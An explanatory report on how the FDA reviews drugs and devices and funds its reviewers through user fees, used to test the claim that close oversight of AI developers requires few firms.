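# Product approval funded by user fees: how the FDA oversees thousands of firms, and whether AI models could be approved the same way

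## The claim that close oversight needs few firms

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines and the riskier kinds of medical device may be sold in the United States. Its main power over them is premarket approval, which means that a company may not sell such a product until the agency has examined evidence about it and agreed. (In device law, "premarket approval", or PMA, is also the name of one specific pathway.) The company that submits the product and is responsible for it is called the sponsor, and it need not be the company that discovered the drug. Sponsors pay much of the cost of the agency's review work through user fees, which they owe by statute.

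The FDA closely oversees many companies. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, cites the agency's 2023 figures: around 20,000 prescription drugs and 6,500 medical device products, with 10,508 registered facilities for human drugs and 25,901 for devices. One company may own several facilities, but the companies still number in the thousands.

Several people have proposed that governments regulate advanced AI in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime to the US Congress in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Most such proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation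 for a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it.

Some writers on AI policy hold that a regulator can watch developers closely only while there are few of them. If they are right, the FDA ought not to work, or ought to work badly. Their view rests on a short argument:

- Close oversight takes expert time for each firm, because somebody has to learn how the firm works, read what it submits and check whether it is true.
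- Expert time is scarce.
- Therefore oversight grows shallower as firms multiply.

Bank examinations give an idea of how much labour close oversight can take. According to an essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), teams of up to a dozen people spend six to twelve weeks on each one. At the top of both ranges, one examination takes 144 weeks of staff time, or nearly three years of work for one full-time employee.

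### Who makes the claim about AI

Michael Bennett makes the claim most plainly in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how nuclear and financial regulators work. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank groups. That is 120 to 160 people for eight firms, and a thousand firms would need at least 15,000 at the same staffing level. Bennett concludes that the cost is manageable only for a small number of entities, and notes that the United States has 54 nuclear power plants. By this measure, frontier AI looks well suited to close oversight, since he counts three to six US companies at the point where catastrophic risks arise.

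*Certified Safe* makes a similar argument about approval. More firms, and especially more development sites and more varied model designs, would make scrutiny of each project less reliable. With few projects at once, a regulator could use fewer experts and finish sooner. The proposal considers the number of firms a minor problem because training a frontier model costs so much, perhaps $1 billion by 2027 according to the estimate it cites.

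Carpenter and Ezell are more careful. They observe that the number of drug companies, though large, is "not so large as to defy manageability", and that far fewer companies are active in the market for any one disease. They suggest that approval regulation may be feasible partly because a few large firms dominate the industry, but say that no mathematical or empirical proof of this exists.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take the small number of developers as a starting point. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier and propose that the law cover those companies instead of particular models. They do not argue that close oversight must fail in a larger industry, but they warn that broad regulation would draw attention away from the gravest risks and that the US government is already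 short of technical expertise.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the same reasoning to chip production. He argues that governments can feasibly monitor the production of new AI chips because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the leading AI projects, makes a similar argument about the US government's attention, which is limited because there is only one President. Fewer projects would therefore mean closer integration with the state. But the note adds that with fewer rival projects, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice.

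Many companies build AI models but few build the best ones, so whether AI has few firms depends on which are counted. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, refer to a handful of private companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, finds that model-making is the least concentrated part. Its index for models, measured by firm, is about 500 on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. Twenty firms of equal size would also score 500.

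The number of firms to oversee also depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the most capable models of the day, the number will probably stay small, since only so many firms can be near the front. But *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) used the word for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The number of firms able to build those can grow every year as training gets cheaper, so a regulator that wanted to cover every dangerous model could not count on the industry staying small. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 projection that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, then over $150 million, would fall to $1 million by 2028.

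### The premises that the FDA example challenges

The FDA's main work is organized around products. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug regulation targets the molecule even more than the firm. A sponsor with one new drug under review takes up one review's worth of expert time, and a sponsor with none takes up very little. The number of firms therefore matters mostly because it affects how many products are submitted. This weakens the premise that close oversight takes expert time for each firm.

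Approval regulation also weakens the premise that close oversight needs few firms, because the sponsor does most of the work. The sponsor pays experts to run the experiments and assemble the evidence, and the regulator's experts check what they have done. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main costs of such a system come from the experiments, and that the agency's decision accounts for much less.

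User fees affect the premise that expert time is scarce, because they can let a regulator's income grow with its work. Suppose a regulator has *E* hours of expert time a year and *N* firms to oversee. Each firm gets *E/N* hours on average, so if *N* doubles while *E* stays fixed, each gets half as much. Suppose instead that every submission brings in a fee *F* and an hour of expert time costs *c*. Each submission then pays for *F/c* hours of review, however many firms there are. The FDA's actual fee rules are more complicated, but they follow the same principle.

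The formula assumes that the regulator can hire people at the price *c*, which is doubtful for AI. *Certified Safe* reports that about 15 percent of Americans work in government, compared with about 9 percent of people with doctorates and about 5 percent of those with doctorates in AI. Fees can fix a shortage of money, but they help with a shortage of people only to the extent that higher pay attracts them, and new reviewers need time to learn the job. Fees also cannot remove any limit that comes from having only one President.

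### Impossible, more costly or shallower

People who say that close oversight needs few firms may mean that overseeing many firms closely is impossible, or only that it takes more money and staff. They may also mean that review becomes shallower when there are many firms, because the regulator still looks at every firm but requires less evidence about each product and spends less expert time checking it.

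One working example of close oversight across thousands of firms would refute the claim that such oversight is impossible, but not the claim that many firms cost more to oversee than few. An agency that spends billions of dollars a year reviewing the products of thousands of sponsors is what one would expect if the second claim were true.

Whether oversight is shallow is harder to judge, because one would need to compare how much scrutiny each product gets now with how much the same agency would give it if there were fewer products. The fact that the FDA operates doesn't settle this, and neither would an average, since an agency can keep a few reviews deep by making the rest light. If the FDA looked only briefly at most of the products it allows onto the market, it would hardly count as an example of close oversight.

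Hardly anyone in this debate claims that closely overseeing many firms is strictly impossible. Bennett writes about cost, and *Certified Safe* warns that scrutiny would become slower and less reliable. Carpenter and Ezell come closest, suggesting that feasibility depends in part on oligopoly, but they are describing the drug industry, which the FDA already regulates. They don't see the FDA as a counterexample because they think this industry, despite its thousands of companies, is concentrated enough to manage, particularly when considered one disease at a time. They and someone who cites the FDA against them would disagree partly about what "few" means.

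### Reviewing products and supervising companies

The word "oversight" also covers two different activities, product review and company supervision. A review starts when a sponsor submits an application and largely ends with a decision, while supervision continues all year, whether or not the company has anything to launch.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for extending the supervision that bank examiners practise to AI. He describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, the legal scholars Conti-Brown and Vanatta likewise contrast this discretion with control through bright-line rules.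 Bennett describes how large banks send in daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, which supervisors spend most of their time reading. Supervisors also meet the bank's managers regularly and occasionally investigate a single topic in depth.

Supervision takes expert time for each firm. A large bank still occupies its supervisory team in a year when it launches no new product. Fees can pay for the team, and Bennett notes that financial regulators commonly get their funding from the firms they regulate, so income can grow with the work, as it can at the FDA. But supervisors can't save time as the FDA does, by looking at a company only when it submits something. The FDA is therefore much better evidence about approving AI models than about supervising AI companies.

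The case for supervising AI companies is that a review tied to release could miss the worst risks. Developers now concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models. Bennett expects the most serious dangers to arise earlier, when a company uses its best unreleased models for its own research, or when somebody steals one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that models are hard for a law to target. Their example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved on earlier models in mathematics and coding largely because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. A legal threshold based on the computing power used in training could easily miss such a gain, and the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the one in California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed that month. Advocates of bank-style supervision make a similar point about finance, calling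 banks "too dynamic for one-time approval" in a passage that the hostile blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026) quotes.

The two activities overlap. The FDA inspects factories and collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, and Wills lists food and drug safety among the fields where supervision is well established. His scheme for AI would also include something close to a product veto. The law would forbid developers to train a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision, and the supervisors could then delay a release or require changes to the system. But in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the paper behind the summary, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach to regulation can achieve the goal, because it gives officials so much discretion. He thinks AI meets that condition, though by his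 own test it would not if approving models one at a time could achieve the goal.

Banking regulators handle large numbers of firms by sorting them into tiers by risk, so that a few get deep scrutiny and the rest get something lighter. Only the eight largest groups receive the fullest version of Federal Reserve supervision, and Bennett suggests a similar arrangement for AI if the number of capable developers grows. The lighter tiers can still hold a lot of risk. In the spring of 2023 regulators closed First Republic Bank, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, none of which was among the eight. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, ranks them as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history. Closer supervision might not have saved them, and people still disagree about whether the fault lay partly in the rules on how much capital and ready cash a bank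 must hold.

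## How the FDA reviews a drug or a device before sale

### One new drug, from the first trial to the market

A sponsor first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals, partly to find out which doses are toxic. Before testing the drug in people, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the FDA, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida guide. The IND takes effect and the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which stops the trial, according to the website PolicyRisk.

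Trials in people have three phases. Carpenter and Ezell describe Phase I as a test of basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in people who have it. The FDA learns the results on roughly the same schedule as the sponsor, though in less detail, and the two sides talk often. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* on prescription drugs lists 4,936 meeting requests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Sponsors also submitted 107 trial plans for formal assessment and 288 responses to clinical holds that year.

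If the trials go well, the sponsor submits a New Drug Application, or a biologics license application for a biological product such as a vaccine. The application must include reports on every study, from animal tests to Phase III, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients. It must also include a proposed label and any information about abuse of the drug.

The FDA then has 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. This check keeps specialists from spending months on an incomplete application. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists the grounds for refusing to file an application, which include missing data, foreign documents without an English translation, and no statement that the laboratory studies followed the required standards. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for an informal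 conference and then insist that the FDA file the application "over protest".

Once the FDA accepts an application for review, a team of specialists divides the work. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an FDA handbook, describes reviewers repeating or extending the sponsor's analyses. A medical reviewer might check whether the drug works in a group of patients that the sponsor never analysed separately, or redo an analysis because they disagree with the sponsor about which patients to include. Meanwhile, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data. If hard questions remain, the FDA can call a public meeting of outside experts.

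A project manager collects the reviews and inspection reports, the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides, usually six to ten months into the review. To approve the drug, the FDA must find that it meets the legal standards for safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling, but the regulation lets the agency judge what kind of data it needs and how much. If the drug doesn't meet the standards, the FDA sends a complete response letter describing the problems, and the sponsor can fix them and resubmit, or give up.

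According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. Sponsors drop most weak drugs before they apply, so these rates alone do not show that the reviewers are lenient.

A sponsor still has duties after a drug is approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018), the FDA can require further studies, written guides for patients or doctors, and limits on distribution. It often requires studies. Of the 73 applications for new active ingredients and biological products that sponsors filed in fiscal 2024, at least 40 were approved with follow-up studies attached. A sponsor must also file a further request, called a supplement, to add a new use for the drug or make a major change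 to its ingredients or packaging.

### Devices and generic drugs

Many products take a shorter route. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the kind of review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). High-risk devices (Class III) need premarket approval (PMA). Moderate-risk devices (Class II) generally go through 510(k), in which the sponsor compares its device with one already on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device too novel for such a comparison can use the De Novo route. Most low-risk devices (Class I) need no review before sale.

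Generic drugs also have their own approval route. The maker of a generic has to show that its copy is bioequivalent to the original drug, meaning roughly that the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. Because the FDA has already approved the original, the maker doesn't have to prove again that the drug is safe and effective.

| Route | Example | What the FDA asks before sale |
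|---|---|---|
| New drug application | A new medicine | Has the sponsor shown that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use? |
| Generic drug application | A copy of an approved medicine | Is the copy bioequivalent to the original, with sound manufacturing and labelling? |
| PMA | A replacement heart valve | Does the evidence, including clinical evidence, show that this device is safe and effective? |
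| De Novo | A novel device of moderate risk | Can the FDA's ordinary controls, plus any special ones, keep the device safe and effective? |
| 510(k) | An X-ray system | Is the device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale? |
| Exempt | A bandage | Nothing |

For generic drugs and 510(k) devices, FDA reviewers compare the product with an older one instead of judging it from scratch. This saves the agency and the company a great deal of work. Relying on the comparison is fairly safe for generics because the active ingredient is the same. A new device can differ more from the older one, so the evidence in a 510(k) application can be much weaker.

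Makers of exempt devices must still register their sites with the FDA, list their devices, follow rules on manufacturing quality and report harm. A company can therefore be registered with the FDA for years without the agency ever reviewing one of its products.

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that later changes the device generally has to submit a PMA supplement or a new 510(k). This process suits heart valves better than software, so in 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to include a plan for future changes in the original submission and then make those changes without a new submission each time.

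### Why the system can take on more products

Because sponsors do the testing, the FDA does a fairly small share of the work on each drug. Clinical trials of a new drug take six to seven years and the agency's review takes six to twelve months, according to the FDA's *Drug Approval*, an older case study. If ten more sponsors submit new drugs, the FDA needs ten more review teams, but it doesn't have to run any trials because the sponsors have already finished them.

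It also helps that a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. If applications pile up, the drugs wait, and none goes on sale unexamined. If an agency had to find bad products after they went on sale, the ones it hadn't yet examined would already be in use. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog could still start reading applications less closely.

The FDA reserves this default for decisions where a mistake could do the most harm. A trial can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. Of the 3,207 manufacturing changes to approved drugs that sponsors reported in fiscal 2024, 1,796 could go ahead before the FDA finished its review. Exempt devices go on sale without any review.

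Sponsors further reduce the FDA's workload by dropping drugs themselves. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting compiled records of drugs in development in the United States over about 30 years. Of the 16,723 drugs that had reached trials in people, sponsors submitted 2,789, or one in six, for FDA approval. They had abandoned the others or left their status unresolved. The FDA had to oversee trials of all these drugs but never had to review a full application for most of them.

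### How a veto changes what firms test

Sponsors drop drugs partly because of how they expect the FDA to decide. Carpenter and Ting modeled this with one firm and one regulator. Neither knows exactly how good the product is, but the firm has a better idea. The firm can submit the product, withdraw it, or pay for a test whose result both sides see, and it can test at most twice. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

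The model treats the firm's initial estimate of quality as if it came from *n* earlier trials, of which *a* succeeded. After further tests, the expected quality is

(*a* + new successes) / (*n* + new tests).

Suppose *n* is 8 and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.39. A fairly strong product with *a* = 3 starts at 3/8, or 0.375, which is slightly too low. One successful test raises it to 4/9, or about 0.44, and the product qualifies. A weaker product with *a* = 2 starts at 0.25 and needs two successes in a row to reach 4/10. After one failure, it can pass only if the regulator mistakes it for a stronger product, and the firm may decide that another test isn't worth the money.

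If the regulator had no veto, the firm in this model would have no reason to test, since tests cost money and any product it sold would earn something. Real firms also test to convince doctors and to protect themselves from lawsuits. With the veto, firms test, and they withdraw some of the weaker products on their own. But the regulator can't see *a*, so it still approves some products that fall just below its standard and rejects some that would meet it.

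It would be too simple to conclude that a veto always leads to more testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analyse a firm that pays for research bit by bit while both sides update the probability that its product is good. The firm stops when this probability is high enough to win approval, or so low that going on isn't worth the cost. The regulator gains *B* from approving a good product and loses *L* from approving a bad one, so approval is better than rejection once the probability exceeds

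*L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a bad drug does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the cutoff for approval is a 75% chance that the drug is good. The paper compares three arrangements that roughly match stages in the history of US drug law.

- In the early twentieth century a company could put a drug on the market and let doctors decide whether to use it. In the model, the firm makes one take-it-or-leave-it request, and it stops testing as soon as the probability reaches 0.75.
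- In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before sale, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. A regulator with this power holds out for a higher probability, say 0.9, because the firm pays for the research. Approval is now harder to reach, so the firm also gives up sooner on a doubtful product, perhaps when the probability falls to 0.3 instead of 0.2.
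- In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress strengthened the FDA again, and the agency began to set standards for each stage of testing. In the model, a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance often does best to choose a slightly lower one, such as 0.85. That keeps the firm from giving up so early, and both sides gain.

(Only the 0.75 follows from the formula; the other numbers are for illustration.)

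A stronger veto therefore means more testing of promising products and less testing of doubtful ones. Fewer doubtful products then reach the regulator, which helps if it has too few reviewers, but patients lose out because some of the drugs that firms abandon would have worked. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research costs money, firms give up too early under all three arrangements. The problem is smallest when the firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it request, and largest when the regulator can keep asking for more evidence but can't commit to a standard. If testing were free and delay did no harm, a regulator committed to a standard would make no mistakes. If testing is expensive enough, society does better when the firm has more power.

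A veto also affects how firms behave over many years. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents. Even a rich company therefore depends on approvals it doesn't have yet. If the FDA thinks well of a company, its next drug may have a better chance of approval and a shorter wait. A company caught hiding a bad result puts its later products at risk, so companies have a reason to be honest even when nobody is checking.

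The incentive to be honest is weaker for a company with only one drug, because it has no later application to lose. The number of companies could therefore matter even if the number of products stayed the same, because each company would have fewer products and less to lose by cheating.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a firm's experience matters. Carpenter and Ting identified mistaken approvals by signs such as later safety withdrawals abroad, and measured experience by the number of INDs a firm had filed. Among larger firms whose drugs spent a long time in development, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with a 9-percentage-point fall in bad approvals. Their model predicts the opposite for drugs with short development times, but the evidence for this was mixed, and the samples were small. They attribute the pattern to the cost of testing rather than the fear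 of losing future approvals.

### What "thousands of firms" means

The FDA's workload figures count submissions, so they give only an upper limit on the number of companies that made them. The FDA received the following submissions for brand-name drugs and biological products in fiscal 2024.

| Type of submission | Number |
|---|---|
| Original applications | 129 |
| Resubmitted applications | 53 |
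| Supplements about effectiveness, such as new uses | 297 |
| Resubmitted supplements about effectiveness | 9 |
| Supplements about manufacturing | 3,207 |
| Total | 3,695 |

By the end of September 2025, the agency had acted on all but four of the submissions, which accounts for the 3,691 review actions in its report. Manufacturing changes make up 87 percent of the submissions. Original applications make up less than 4 percent, or 129, and 56 of these were for drugs whose active ingredient was not new. So at most 129 sponsors filed an original application that year, and fewer if any sponsor filed more than one.

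The FDA also counted 12,770 procedural actions for the same year. About 92 percent of them concern meetings, and one meeting can count several times because the agency separately records its reply to the request, the scheduling and the minutes. But neither total includes the review of INDs, label changes and annual reports, or the monitoring of drugs already on sale. The totals also exclude devices and generic drugs, hundreds of which the FDA approves each year, according to PolicyRisk.

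Other figures are much larger, but they aren't counts of companies either. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) report an average of 11,730 active commercial INDs in fiscal 2023 and 2024. The agency expected to collect 2,929 annual program fees for approved products in fiscal 2025. A large company can hold dozens of INDs and owe many of those fees.

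The FDA had 10,508 drug facilities and 25,901 device facilities on its register in 2023. If fewer than a thousand companies owned all the device facilities, they would average about 26 each, which is hard to believe, so it is fair to say that the register includes thousands of device companies. The same is probably true of drug companies but less certain, since a thousand companies could own all the drug facilities with an average of just over ten each. Many registered companies never submit anything for approval themselves, because they make only exempt devices or manufacture products under contract for a sponsor.

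In-depth review is much rarer than registration. The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to Hovhannisyan's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025*. American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development* gives an average of just under 56 novel drugs and biological products a year over a decade.

The number of full drug reviews has not grown much lately. Sponsors filed about 142 original applications a year in both fiscal 2013 to 2017 and fiscal 2023 to 2024, with a peak of 175 in 2021, according to the FDA. Between the same two periods, the average number of active commercial INDs rose by 51 percent, meeting requests by 58 percent and manufacturing supplements by 32 percent. The FDA's added work has therefore come from overseeing trials, advising sponsors and checking changes to existing drugs. The FDA may well be able to review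 twice as many new drugs in full, but it did not have to in these years.

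## How user fees pay for the reviewers

Companies pay for most of this work, under an arrangement that dates from 1992. The law then gave the FDA 180 days to review most new drug applications, but the agency took more than three times as long on average, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, a history by the biotechnology trade group BIO. The FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. Drug companies came to support fees on the condition that the fees were reasonable, that the FDA spent all of the money on improving its reviews, and that it committed to review goals, which are time limits for reviewing a stated share of applications.

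The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) put this bargain into law. Over the next ten years the FDA's drug review staff grew from 1,277 to 2,365 staff-years. (A staff-year is one full-time employee's work for a year.)

The FDA's power to charge the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry's trade groups and writes a letter listing its commitments on review times, meetings and hiring plans, as American Action Forum explains. Congress has renewed the act six times, most recently in 2022, and has often changed the terms. Since the 2002 renewal, the FDA has been able to spend fees on watching for harm after a drug goes on sale, at first only for three years after approval. In 2017 Congress dropped separate fees for factories and supplements, leaving an application fee, which a sponsor pays when it submits a new drug,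 and a program fee, which it pays every year for each approved product. Each strength of a drug in each form counts as a separate product, so a sponsor can owe several program fees for a single drug, up to a limit of five per approved application.

The FDA's current authority to collect user fees ends on September 30, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the agency published a proposed commitment letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032 on August 14, 2026. Congress is due to receive the final version by January 15, 2027. If Congress doesn't renew the authority before it expires, the FDA can no longer collect the fees. BIO recalls that in past rounds the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the deadline approached.

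Congress extended user fees to medical devices in 2002 and to generic drugs in 2012. Both programs also expire at the end of September 2027.

### From a revenue target to a fee

The FDA uses a formula in the statute to calculate the total it needs to collect, then divides this target among the companies it expects to pay. It doesn't charge each sponsor what its own review costs. *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gives a target of $1,478.74 million for the year that ended in September 2025.

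| Part of the formula | Fiscal 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | 1,358.76 |
| Inflation | 55.94 |
| Recruiting and keeping scientific staff | 4.00 |
| Capacity planning adjustment | 1.52 |
| New posts promised in the 2022 deal | 14.15 |
| Operating reserve | 5.01 |
| Other costs of the 2022 deal | 39.36 |
| Target revenue | 1,478.74 |

The base is the previous year's target without the last two additions. So when the FDA raises the target to pay for a new reviewer, that money stays in the base and keeps paying for the reviewer in later years.

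For inflation, the FDA combines the growth in its average pay with the growth in consumer prices around Washington. Pay made up about 63 percent of the program's costs and had risen by an average of 3.85 percent a year. Local prices had risen by 4.56 percent. The adjustment is therefore

0.6286 × 3.8539% + 0.3714 × 4.5616% = 4.12%.

The capacity planning adjustment raises revenue when sponsors submit more work. The FDA first forecasts the number of applications, meetings, active trials and other items it will have to handle. It converts these into staff-years, using records of how its employees spend their time, and compares the result with the staff it has. Managers then decide how many of the missing posts they would need and could fill, and multiply that number by the cost of a post.

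For fiscal 2025, the drug center had 2,055 staff-years available for direct review and forecast a need for 2,078, a gap of 23. Managers cut this to 4, partly because the 2022 deal already paid for three overlapping posts. At $380,675 each, the four posts added $1,522,700 to the target. The center for biological products forecast a gap of 15 but asked for no extra money, since the deal already covered 12 of the posts. Managers had cut much more in fiscal 2023, when the drug center forecast a gap of 151 staff-years and took money for 27.

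The FDA must keep a reserve of unspent fees large enough to run the program for 10 to 14 weeks, in case fees come in late or Congress fails to pass a budget. It expected to end fiscal 2024 with $270.8 million, enough for 9.82 weeks, so it added $5.0 million to reach 10.

By law, 20 percent of the target comes from application fees and 80 percent from program fees. The FDA expected about 69 full application fees, the average over the previous ten years, and 2,929 program fees. (An application that needs no clinical data pays half the fee and counts as half.) The two fees were then

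- application fee: 0.20 × $1,478,740,000 / 68.619 = $4,310,002
- program fee: 0.80 × $1,478,740,000 / 2,929 = $403,889

Products already on sale therefore provide most of the money, and a company with several approved drugs helps pay for the review of its competitors' new ones. Relying on existing products keeps the FDA's income fairly steady. In fiscal 2024 application fees brought in 25 percent less than the agency had forecast, but program fees brought in 6 percent more, and the total was almost exactly on target. The next year the agency collected the equivalent of 68 full application fees, close to its forecast, and 2,781 program fees. The total was 4 percent below target, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

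The formula also means that more applications bring in more money only temporarily. If the number of paying applications doubled and stayed there, the FDA would collect about $296 million extra in the first year. But as the average rose to reflect the higher number, the fee would fall toward half its old level, and application fees would again raise 20 percent of the target. For income to keep up with the work, the FDA has to raise the target through the capacity planning adjustment or the next five-year deal. The formula does not include the number of companies.

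### Rates for fiscal 2027

The rates for the year that began in October 2026 show how much the programs differ. They come from RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs, and the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page gives the same rates for brand-name drugs.

| Fee | Standard rate | Small-firm rate |
|---|---|---|
| New drug application with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Waiver possible for a first application |
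| New drug application without clinical data | $2,300,376 | Waiver possible for a first application |
| Program fee, per approved drug product per year | $416,857 | None |
| Generic drug application | $375,684 | None |
| Generic drug company, per year | $1,927,291 | $192,729 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |

The fee for a new drug with clinical data is about 160 times the fee for a 510(k). Fees in the generic drug program include one for each factory and one for each company. A medium-sized company pays $770,916 for the company fee.

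### What Congress must still pay

Fees are supposed to add to the FDA's public funding, so the statute sets three conditions to stop Congress from cutting its own contribution as fees rise. Congress must give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses, excluding fees and adjusted for inflation, as it did in fiscal 1997. Congress must also specify in its annual spending laws how much the FDA may collect in fees. Finally, the FDA must spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review.

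The minimum for drug review is what the FDA spent in 1997, about $148.0 million, adjusted for consumer prices. For fiscal 2025 this came to

$147,959,689 × 1.943594 = $287.6 million,

and the agency spent $399.0 million. The first condition is even easier to meet. The FDA's public funding for salaries and expenses was $3,522 million, more than twice the required $1,594 million.

These conditions set a minimum for public money but don't protect its share of the total. The minimum rises only with consumer prices, while fees have risen much faster. The FDA collected $329 million in fees over the first five-year period, and $1,458 million in fiscal 2025 alone. Fees paid for 77 percent of the program's spending that year.

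The minimum public spending required for drug review can also hurt the FDA's other work. In years when Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay increases, the agency may cut that work to meet the minimum, according to the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. The proposed device fee deal for 2028 to 2032 would loosen the equivalent rules to give the agency more flexibility when budgets are tight.

### What the money buys

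In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1,758.6 million on the drug program, of which $1,359.7 million came from fees. The total supported 5,153 staff-years, at an average of about $341,000 each. That average includes contracts, rent, computer systems and shared services as well as pay. Pay and benefits alone averaged about $227,000 per staff-year in fiscal 2024.

Only about half of this staff time goes to direct review. When the FDA set its fiscal 2025 fees, the two centers that review drugs and biological products had about 2,550 staff-years available for direct review. The rest of the program's staff time goes to other work the law allows, including policy, research, management and safety monitoring after approval. Dividing 5,153 by the number of new drug applications would therefore greatly overstate how many people examine each one.

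Drug fees can pay for only part of the FDA's oversight of drug companies. They can fund a factory inspection that is part of a pending review, but generally not routine inspections after approval, and they can't fund checks of advertisements for products already on the market. The agency needs other money for those routine inspections and advertising checks, so its oversight of companies can fall behind even when fee income keeps up with product reviews.

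### Money without reviewers

A larger budget helps only if the FDA can hire people and keep them. By the end of fiscal 2025, the drug center had filled one of the four reviewer posts that the capacity planning adjustment paid for. Four posts are a tiny part of the program, but hiring has long been a problem. The FDA lists it among the reasons it has historically spent less than it had, along with the rules on spending public funds and uncertainty about when money will arrive.

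The 2022 deal provided for 352 new posts over five years. The FDA hired 151 people in the first year and 100 of a planned 138 in the second. It then moved more of the hiring to later years, leaving 82 posts to fill in fiscal 2025.

In February 2025 the government dismissed more than 1,000 FDA employees who were still on probation, then moved to rehire about 300, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. The head of AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, estimated that the FDA's device center had lost at least 180 of its roughly 2,000 staff, including many whose salaries came from user fees.

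A larger cut followed on April 1, when the government dismissed about 3,500 people, more than 15 percent of the agency's workforce. Officials said the cut would not affect reviewers or inspectors. But according to Skadden's *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products in Development* (2025), it removed many people who support them, including staff who write guidance and project managers who keep sponsors informed about their applications. Others resigned, and the FDA soon let reviewers work from home again at least two days a week, according to ABC News' *FDA reverses course on telework after layoffs and resignations threaten basic operations*.

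Fee funding gave these employees no legal protection from dismissal. Steven Grossman, an FDA regulation consultant quoted by RAPS, argued that the government could dismiss staff without breaking the fee agreements, regardless of who paid them.

The cuts also threatened to end the fees. Gaffney (2025) warned in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy* that the agency might spend too little public money to be legally allowed to collect fees, and would then have to send home thousands more staff. The government had dismissed many of the people who negotiated the fee deals, and the FDA later asked some of them back, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rehires User Fee Negotiators After Mass Employee Layoffs*. For drugs, at least, the agency met all the legal conditions for fiscal 2025.

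The annual staffing figures barely show the cuts, because half of fiscal 2025 had passed before the April layoffs and the FDA counts approved leave as time worked. The drug program used 5,153 staff-years that year, up from 5,001 the year before. Staff-years at the drug center fell slightly, from 3,528 to 3,487, but growth elsewhere more than offset the fall.

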